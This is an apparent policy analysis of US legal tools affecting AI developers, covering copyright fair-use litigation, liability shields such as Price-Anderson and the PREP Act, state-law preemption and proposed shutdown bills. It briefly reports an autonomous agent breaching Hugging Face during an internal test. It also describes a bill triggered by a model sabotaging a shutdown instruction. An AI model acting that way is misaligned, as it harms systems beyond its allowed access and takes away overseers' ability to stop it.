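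The example also doesn't show that developers need to train for free, because officials could use the model in the same way if OpenAI paid the *Times* for a license. The department would have to show that license fees would prevent companies from building such models or seriously delay them, but in a footnote it took no position on whether licensing was financially or logistically feasible. It claimed only that paying would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Sag makes the stronger argument that a licensing market cannot supply the trillions of words that a leading model needs.

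A ruling along the lines the department proposed would still leave developers open to suits over how they collect data and what their models produce. The department addressed only training, and it recognized that those other stages might raise separate questions. Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion over how it had collected books, after a court ruled in its favor on training.

### The White House's position on training

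President Trump had sided with AI developers long before the filing. When he presented his AI action plan in July 2025, he said that a successful AI program could not pay for every article or book a model learned from, calling it "not doable." David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, wrote that "without fair use, the U.S. would lose the AI race." OpenAI had made a similar case to the White House in March 2025, asking for looser copyright rules to protect national security and stay ahead of China, according to Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025).

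In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House said that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law. It also encouraged Congress to consider ways for rights holders to license their work collectively, but not to decide when a developer needs a license. According to the Reuters report, the administration had previously said that the courts should settle such questions. The September filing ended the government's silence in the lawsuits, but it was consistent with that position because the department was asking a court to rule.

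The Copyright Office had been more cautious. In a May 2025 report, it treated fair use in training as a question that depends on the facts, including where the developer got the works. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* recounts that the administration soon afterward tried to remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who remains in her job while the courts decide whether it can remove her. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the September filing surprised key agencies. A group of Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee criticized the filing in a brief to the court, and then in November twelve House Democrats demanded an explanation from the Justice Department.

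The department told Stein that he owed no deference to Perlmutter's view, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. Under the same ruling, Stein can also disagree with the department. Courts defer to officials on military needs, but whether training is fair use is a question of how to interpret the Copyright Act.

### How the publishers replied

The news publishers told Stein that the statement deserved "no weight at all", according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). They pointed out that the department had filed before the parties submitted their evidence and had not addressed the Copyright Office's views on pirated sources. Weld (2026) reports in *News Groups Call Out DOJ's Backing Of Fair Use In AI Fight* that they also considered the statement inconsistent with the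 facts of the case.

The publishers' answer on national security was mostly about money. They argued that license fees are small next to what AI developers already spend, and that developers have already signed licenses. A *Times* spokesman said that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" and accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. The publishers are probably right that OpenAI could afford to license large news archives. Existing licenses are weaker evidence that developers could reach deals with the millions of smaller owners whose work they also copied, since many of those owners would be hard to find.

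Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6. Both sides had finished their written arguments by November 24, and he had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

National security would matter more if OpenAI loses and Stein has to choose a remedy. In its original complaint, the *Times* asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Stein would have to weigh the same interests the Supreme Court weighed in the sonar case, and the Pentagon could submit evidence about which of its systems use OpenAI's models. The Justice Department has argued that a few outputs reproducing articles would not justify cutting off training. Stein could decline to order a model destroyed and still order OpenAI to pay.

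### Stewart Baker's plan for compulsory licenses

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, wanted the president to act without waiting for the courts. In *Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), he argued that statutory damages let plaintiffs demand far more than any harm they suffered. He guessed that a pirated download costs most authors a couple of dollars in lost royalties, which would make the settlement's $3,000 a book look like a punishment. With about forty suits pending before different judges, he expected a decade of uncertainty during which American companies would fall behind China's.

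His proposal had several parts:

1. The president would use the Defense Production Act to order copyright owners to license their works to AI companies that work with the Defense Department.
2. A single forum within the executive branch would set a reasonable royalty, in place of many juries.
3. The Act's rules against hoarding and price-gouging would keep the royalty low.
4. The president could probably set aside copyright remedies that got in the way, because the Act lets him proceed "without regard to the limitations of existing law".

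The last part depends on a misreading. The quoted phrase comes from section 303(b), in Title III, where Congress applied it to "purchases, commitments to purchase, and resales" by the government. The phrase lets officials buy industrial goods without following the usual procurement rules, as long as Congress has appropriated the money. It does not apply to the Title I power to set priorities and allocate materials, which Baker would use to compel licenses. Officials could perhaps use Title III to buy training licenses from willing owners, but not to cancel a lawsuit.

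Title I is a poor fit too. The president may allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but a copyright license is a promise not to sue, which is none of these in the ordinary sense. Baker reasoned that copyright owners had in effect acknowledged, by suing, that they were suppliers to a defense industry. But most of them have never sold training licenses, so an order would require them to start a new line of business. The president's power over the civilian market also depends on scarcity, and a developer that copies a novel does not reduce the supply for anyone else. The rule against hoarding likewise targets people who stockpile scarce materials.

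Section 104 of the Act, which Baker did not discuss, is an even bigger obstacle. It provides that nothing in the Act authorizes wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. A royalty that officials set and owners have to accept looks very much like a price control.

He compared his forum to the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets the price of certain compulsory music licenses. Congress created both by statute. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that copyright owners have a constitutional right to a jury when they seek statutory damages. A president could not take that right away by moving their cases to an executive agency. Section 707 would not help developers in the existing suits either, because they did the copying at issue before there was any order to obey.

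Baker's complaint about damages is stronger than his legal solution. The maximum award for the *Bartz* class was more than $72 billion, and a company facing even a small chance of losing that much has good reason to settle a case it might win. But Baker also cited observers who thought Anthropic had escaped $1 trillion in liability. That figure is about $150,000 for each of the seven million pirated books, most of which were not part of the class.

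His prediction about progress has not come true so far for the company he wrote about. Nine months after his article, Anthropic released Fable 5, which Commerce considered powerful enough to restrict. But one settlement does not show how forty would affect progress, and a smaller developer might not survive a payment of that size.

### Copying on the government's behalf

Congress has already shielded private companies from some copyright suits. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), when a contractor or anyone else infringes a copyright while "acting for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government", the owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner can recover reasonable compensation, including at least the minimum statutory damages, but cannot get an injunction or the $150,000 per work available for willful infringement. A parallel provision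 covers patents.

Section 1498 therefore applies only if the copying is for the government and the government has agreed to it. If the Army hired a developer to train a model on copyrighted repair manuals and approved the copying, the manuals' publishers would have to sue the United States rather than the developer. The developer would need to get that approval in writing, because the standard consent clause in federal contracts covers patented inventions and doesn't mention copyright.

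Most commercial training would fail the first condition. OpenAI copied books and articles to build products for the public, and selling a version to the Pentagon later does not change why it made the copies. The same is probably true of the general training behind Claude Gov or the Grok Gov Model, though not of extra training that an agency ordered for its own version. The question would be harder if the government paid a developer to train a model from scratch and the developer then also sold it to businesses. A court might have to decide how much of the copying was for each customer.

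The government can give its consent after a suit has begun. In 2023 the Justice Department told a federal court in Delaware that the United States, not Moderna, should answer for patent claims over COVID-19 vaccine doses made under a federal contract. The department could have tried something similar for OpenAI, but in a footnote to its September filing it told Stein that it was not claiming that the government had authorized the copying or that the copying was for the government's benefit.

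Government consent would have made taxpayers liable. For as many works as were listed in *Bartz*, the minimum statutory damages alone would be $362 million. If the department's fair-use argument succeeds, the government pays nothing and the copyright owners receive no compensation for the use of their works in training.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The largest corporate dispute over a frontier developer also ended without being decided on national security grounds. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued in federal court in California in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. He sought tens of billions of dollars and a reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied him a preliminary injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial.

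At that trial, in May 2026, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge adopted the finding. The outcome depended on when Musk knew enough to bring his claims, and OpenAI's value to the military was irrelevant to that question. The Justice Department had filed a statement of interest in this case too, jointly with the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025, but it concerned antitrust law, including the rules against one person sitting on the boards of competing companies.

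## Legal instruments that would make a priority last

How long a priority for national security would last depends heavily on its legal form. Officials have relied mostly on orders, contract terms and court filings to put national security first, and a new administration could withdraw many of those quickly.

### Six instruments compared

| Instrument | Who can revoke it? | Does it bind state courts? | Does it reach private plaintiffs? | Can a court review it? | When does it lapse? |
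|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any later president; Congress, if it rests on delegated power | Only if a statute or the Constitution supports it | Usually not | Yes, usually once officials act on it | On revocation, or on a date in the order |
| Agency order, such as an export-control letter | The agency or the president | Yes, if a statute authorizes it | Indirectly, by giving a company an excuse for breaking a contract | Yes, but very narrowly for export controls | When the agency lifts it, or on its own end date |
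| Contract clause, such as "any lawful use" | The parties; the government can often end the contract alone | Only as a contract between its parties | No | Yes, if a party sues | When the contract ends |
| Government intervention in a suit | The Justice Department, by withdrawing | No | Only if the judge agrees to end or narrow the suit | Yes, in the case itself and on appeal | When the case ends |
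| Existing emergency statute, such as the Defense Production Act | Congress; the president decides whether to use it | Yes | Yes, where it protects companies from liability | Yes, to varying degrees | Most of that Act on December 11, 2026, but not section 707, its liability shield |
| New act of Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Yes | Yes, if its text covers them | Yes, at least on constitutional grounds | On its sunset date, or never |

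State courts matter because most contract, nuisance and injury claims arise under state law. Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme and requires state judges to follow it. Federal statutes therefore bind state courts, as do agency orders that stay within their statutory authority. A presidential directive without underlying legal authority does not bind them, as the Supreme Court held of President Bush's directive in *Medellín v. Texas*.

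President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), shows the limits of an executive order. It opens with a claim that AI leadership will promote "national and economic security", but ends with the standard provision that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government "or any other person". A developer therefore could not use it as a defense in a suit brought by a customer or a neighbor.

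A government intervention in one case can set a precedent for later ones. If the Fifth Circuit ruled in the xAI case that the government may dismiss a citizen suit, every later administration could use that power in Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. Each could also decline to use it, so AI companies could not count on being protected. Only a statute can give a company a defense that it can raise itself and that the next president cannot take away.

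### Price-Anderson: a cap with compensation behind it

Congress has protected other industries from lawsuits before. In the 1950s, manufacturers and utilities hesitated to build nuclear power plants because a single accident might cost more than any insurer would cover. Congress answered with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now works in two layers:

1. The operator buys private insurance of $500 million for each reactor site.
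2. If an accident costs more than that, every operator of a large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments.

With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims. Claims go to federal court, and after a serious accident operators give up some of their usual defenses, so an injured neighbor does not have to prove negligence. In 2024 Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

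A similar pool for AI would need much larger contributions from each company because there are so few frontier developers. If six companies had to raise $16 billion, each would owe about $2.7 billion. An accident would also be harder to define. Investigators can measure a release of radiation, but a model's errors may do a small amount of harm to each of thousands of people, through decisions that other companies made with it.

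Price-Anderson would not have helped xAI, since it limits damages after an accident and the NAACP is asking for an injunction and penalties.

### The PREP Act: immunity by declaration

Congress gave much stronger protection to makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. The health secretary declares that a disease or other threat is, or may become, a public health emergency and lists the products that officials recommend for countering it. Manufacturers, distributors and the people who administer the products then become immune from nearly all claims for losses the products cause. No court may review the declaration. The only exception to the immunity is a federal suit for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

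Instead of suing, injured people can apply to a federal fund within a year of receiving the product. The fund covers medical costs and lost income but not pain and suffering. By mid-2025, it had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products. Many of the others may have had no merit, but the fund still does not seem a generous substitute for a lawsuit.

Members of Congress have already proposed this model for AI, but for auditors rather than developers. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill on the most powerful models, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Section 5(q) would make those auditors immune from claims over any catastrophe that a model they had assessed later caused. It copies the PREP Act's exception for willful misconduct and its definition of the term. An auditor who followed the rules could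 not, as a matter of law, be guilty of willful misconduct.

The section does not create a compensation fund. A victim could still sue the developer, so the immunity would matter most if the developer had gone bankrupt. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would audit a frontier model if one mistake could cost billions of dollars. But an auditor with immunity has less reason to be thorough, and the main safeguard would be the government's power to revoke the auditor's license.

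### *Boyle* and the SAFETY Act: approved products

The Supreme Court created a shield for military suppliers without any statute. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned when his aircraft crashed off the Virginia coast. His father sued the manufacturer, claiming that the escape hatch opened outward and that water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Court ruled by five votes to four that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment under state law if three conditions hold:

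1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design involves balancing safety against combat needs, and that the government would pay for damages awarded under state law through higher prices. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered bills to protect contractors and passed none.

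An AI developer could satisfy the third condition fairly easily. If the military had used Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and killed someone by mistake, Anthropic could have pointed to Amodei's warning that the model was not reliable enough. The first condition is harder to meet because the Pentagon mostly buys models that developers have already designed, and approving a purchase is not the same as approving a precise design. The defense would fit a targeting feature built to the military's specifications much better than the underlying model.

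Congress extended the idea to civilian buyers after September 11, 2001. When the Department of Homeland Security designates an anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the designation limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance that the department sets. If the department also certifies the technology, courts presume that the seller has the contractor defense, even for products sold to a stadium or an airport. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in giving the department information.

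The Act's protections apply only if there was an act of terrorism. In 2018 the hotel company MGM sued more than 1,000 victims of the previous year's mass shooting in Las Vegas, asking courts to rule that the Act barred their claims because MGM's security contractor was certified. The government had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled in 2019 for up to $800 million.

A certificate for AI models would at least require someone to test the product before protecting its seller. Neither the PREP Act nor the 2008 telephone immunity requires this to the same extent. But developers change their models every few months, while Homeland Security designations usually last at least five years.

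### The 2015 information-sharing law

Some liability shields cover one useful activity instead of a whole product. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, nobody can sue a private company for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack with the government or other companies if it follows the Act's rules, which include removing unrelated personal information. The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. A company that shares a warning about a weakness in its software remains liable for the weakness.

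This is the easiest shield to justify, because the victims of a cyberattack lose very little when companies warn each other. Congress has still struggled to keep it in force. The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. It lapsed during that fall's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse depended on the Act's protections. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who wants free-speech changes, has blocked a long renewal.

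Congress has extended the Act only to December 11, 2026. The House-passed defense bill for 2027 would extend it through 2035, as MeriTalk reported.

### What a statute would have needed to end the xAI suit

None of these laws would have stopped the NAACP's suit over the Southaven turbines. A statute that did so would have needed roughly these four clauses:

1. **Coverage.** "This section applies to any lawsuit, in federal or state court, pending now or filed later, over air pollution from a generator that powers a certified computing facility." The word "pending" is essential, because courts presume that a new law does not change the consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Including state courts would stop neighbors from bringing the same complaint again as a nuisance claim.
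2. **Certification.** "The secretary of defense may certify a facility after finding in writing that a named defense program depends on it, and that no other site or power supply could replace it in time." This would limit the shield to defense needs. It would also require the evidence missing from the Pentagon's declaration about Grok.
3. **Change in the law.** "While the certificate is in force, the operator needs no air permit for the generator and need not meet the limits on hazardous pollutants. The operator owes no penalty for having run it earlier." The first sentence would remove the basis for an injunction, and the second would remove the penalties.
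4. **Dismissal.** "If the attorney general files the certificate, the court shall dismiss the suit unless substantial evidence does not support it." This copies the 2008 telephone immunity, including its light review by a judge.

Three more clauses would make the law much easier to defend, though they would not be necessary to end the suit. Congress could require the operator to install modern pollution controls within 90 days or lose the certificate. It could create a fund, paid for by the operator, to compensate neighbors for medical costs and lost property value. It could also make each certificate expire after a year and require a report to Congress on every renewal.

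Congress could have defeated the permit claims with a simpler law that did not mention security and treated a state's decision that no permit was required as final. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) quotes a Justice Department statement that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had "decided no permit was required". Such a law might not have defeated the claims about formaldehyde and other hazardous pollutants, and it would also have protected every polluter whose state regulator was lenient.

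Any such statute may come too late to keep the turbines running, since xAI has agreed to remove all 69. The clause cancelling past penalties would probably be the most valuable to the company but is also the hardest to defend as a military necessity, because a fine for past pollution does not stop any equipment from running.

### Constitutional limits on ending claims

As the telephone cases showed, Congress can defeat a pending lawsuit by changing the law that governs it, but under *Klein* it cannot tell judges what to conclude from the evidence. *Klein* concerned cotton that the Union had seized during the Civil War. Congress had promised the proceeds to loyal owners, and the Supreme Court treated a presidential pardon as enough to qualify. Congress then directed courts to treat acceptance of a pardon as proof of disloyalty and dismiss the owner's case, but the Court refused.

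Later decisions have left *Klein* with little practical effect. In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), environmental groups sued to protect the northern spotted owl from logging. Congress then passed new rules for the forests, named the pending cases and provided that following the rules would satisfy the older environmental laws. The Court upheld the statute unanimously because Congress had changed the legal standard. The xAI statute would do much the same thing.

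The Supreme Court went further in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016). Victims of terrorism linked to Iran had won judgments against the country and were trying to collect about $1.75 billion that belonged to its central bank. Congress passed a law making those assets available to them, and the law identified the assets by the docket number of the victims' case. The Court upheld the law by six votes to two. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that Congress may apply a new rule to a pending case even when the rule effectively decides it, and that courts have long accepted control by Congress and the President over foreign assets. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that Congress had simply picked the winner.

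A statute that only ordered courts to dismiss a suit would be riskier than one that changed the underlying law. David Patchak had sued over the Interior Department's decision to hold land in trust for a tribe that built a casino near his home in Michigan. In 2014 Congress provided that any suit about the land "shall be promptly dismissed". The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), but no opinion won a majority. Four justices thought Congress had validly removed the courts' jurisdiction. Two others agreed with the result only because they read the law as restoring the government's immunity from suit, and three dissented. The NAACP sued xAI, a private company without such immunity, so those two justices' reasoning would not have helped the company.

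In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Court held that Congress may not reopen a final judgment for damages. If Judge Brown ordered xAI to pay penalties and its appeals ran out, a later statute could not cancel the judgment. Congress could still end a continuing injunction by changing the law it rested on.

The due process clause adds a fairly weak limit. Courts uphold economic laws that reach past conduct if Congress had a rational purpose, and national defense would easily qualify. When the Court upheld the Price-Anderson cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), it found that the Act gave victims a reasonable substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, but left open whether the Constitution required one. A shield that left injured people with nothing would therefore be more legally doubtful than one with a compensation fund.

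The takings clause, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, would not help the NAACP much, because the penalties would go to the Treasury and the group has no property in them. The neighbors have a better argument. In *Richards v. Washington Terminal Co.* (1914), a fan in a railroad tunnel blew smoke and gas into a man's house beside the tunnel. Congress had authorized the railroad, but the Court held that Congress could not excuse so direct and particular an injury without compensation. To rely on *Richards*, someone living half a mile from dozens of turbines would have to show harm well beyond what the whole town endured.

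### The case for a shield

Supporters of a shield can argue that a statute written in advance would let officials act within days. Congress took about two and a half years to protect the telephone companies after customers began suing them. A judge can stop a data center or order a model destroyed in a single ruling, and an appeal may take longer than the military can wait.

They also point to China. Trump's December 2025 order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in which state-by-state rules slow American companies. If a few months' lead in AI has great military value, even a small risk of a long interruption could justify a shield.

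There is little evidence that private suits have slowed frontier developers. xAI more than doubled its turbines while the NAACP's suit was pending, and Anthropic released Fable 5 despite its settlement with authors. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because companies in 1957 were reluctant to build reactors, whereas AI developers are building as fast as they can get chips and electricity. Still, an order to destroy a leading model would be far more disruptive than anything courts have done so far.

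### The case against

The most direct objection to a liability shield is that it leaves the victims of an accident to bear the losses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal test. Under a broad immunity for security research, the victim of such a breach might have no claim against anyone. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) makes a related point about pollution, calling citizen suits "an essential backstop" when regulators do not act.

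Liability shields also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $50 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. With full liability, the test saves the company an expected $80 million (4 percent of $2 billion), which is more than the test costs. If Congress caps liability at $500 million, the expected saving falls to $20 million, and a company that considered nothing else would skip the test.

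Companies also consider their reputation and the risk of regulation. Even full liability is limited, because a developer cannot pay more than it is worth, and the damages from a very large accident could exceed the value of all but the richest companies. Price-Anderson partly solves this by making the whole nuclear industry promise money in advance. That is a good reason to prefer a liability cap with a guaranteed fund to plain immunity, but it is a stronger argument for making developers insure against disasters than for protecting them from ordinary lawsuits.

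### Preemption of state AI laws

Congress has spent more time on state AI laws than on private suits. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could remove some duties that states impose on developers, along with some lawsuits based on those duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

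Trump then tried to discourage such laws by executive order in December, without a statute. He told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force could not by itself displace any state law.

The pressure may have worked anyway in Colorado. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a state law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).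 Legislators may have had other reasons for the change. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override such state laws where the two conflict.

In March, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) recommended that Congress pass a statute barring states from regulating AI development, because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications", and from penalizing a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. The second restriction comes closest to a liability shield. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws against AI developers and would keep their zoning powers over data centers. The White House also asked for faster federal permits for on-site power, which could help a company in xAI's position.

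A bipartisan House draft in June would have preempted some state rules for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, is narrower. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors were aiming at laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still apply laws that do not single out AI developers, so the section would not affect ordinary contract, injury and pollution claims.

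Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since proposed turning the bill into a federal minimum, which would displace only weaker state laws. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

Two House bills would give the government power over developers rather than protect them from plaintiffs. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Developers could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington. No official, "including the President", could restrict a model on that ground except under this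 section.

This would replace less of the informal power that Commerce used against Fable 5 than it appears to. Commerce could argue that section 8 did not cover export controls aimed at foreign military intelligence, such as the Fable 5 order. Until a final order followed, a developer could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. The nineteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 would have fit inside that period. Still, the secretary would have had to notify congressional committees within three days and tell the company how to get the order lifted.

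The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to turn it off. A company that defied the order could owe $20 million a day. The company could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, but asking the department to reconsider would not pause it. The bill would not protect developers from customers' suits, so a developer that obeyed would have to rely on ordinary contract defenses.

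Other proposals would increase developers' liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, and Trahan has a similar bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would impose a duty of care on developers while preempting some state rules.

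### The defense bill and the new majorities

A security measure is most likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill, because Congress has passed that bill for 65 years in a row. The House approved its 2027 version in July, but the Senate has not debated its own. The clearest liability clause in the House bill is section 1706, which renews the 2015 information-sharing law. Members of both parties also want to add limits on chip sales to China. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists domestic supply-chain requirements and AI among the issues in dispute, but it does not list a shield for AI developers against private suits.

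A separate Senate bill on permits would limit litigation more directly. It would give opponents of a project 150 days to bring challenges under four environmental and historic-preservation laws, and restrict who could bring some of those challenges and what remedies courts could order. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it. The Clean Air Act is not among the four laws, so the bill as described would not affect the NAACP's claims.

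Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump's signature unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. The election gave them little reason to protect AI companies. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers.

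For at least the next two years, a shield from private suits would therefore need Democratic votes and a Republican president's approval. Democrats would probably demand something substantial in return, such as mandatory audits, incident reports or a compensation fund. Developers might decide that facing the lawsuits would cost them less.
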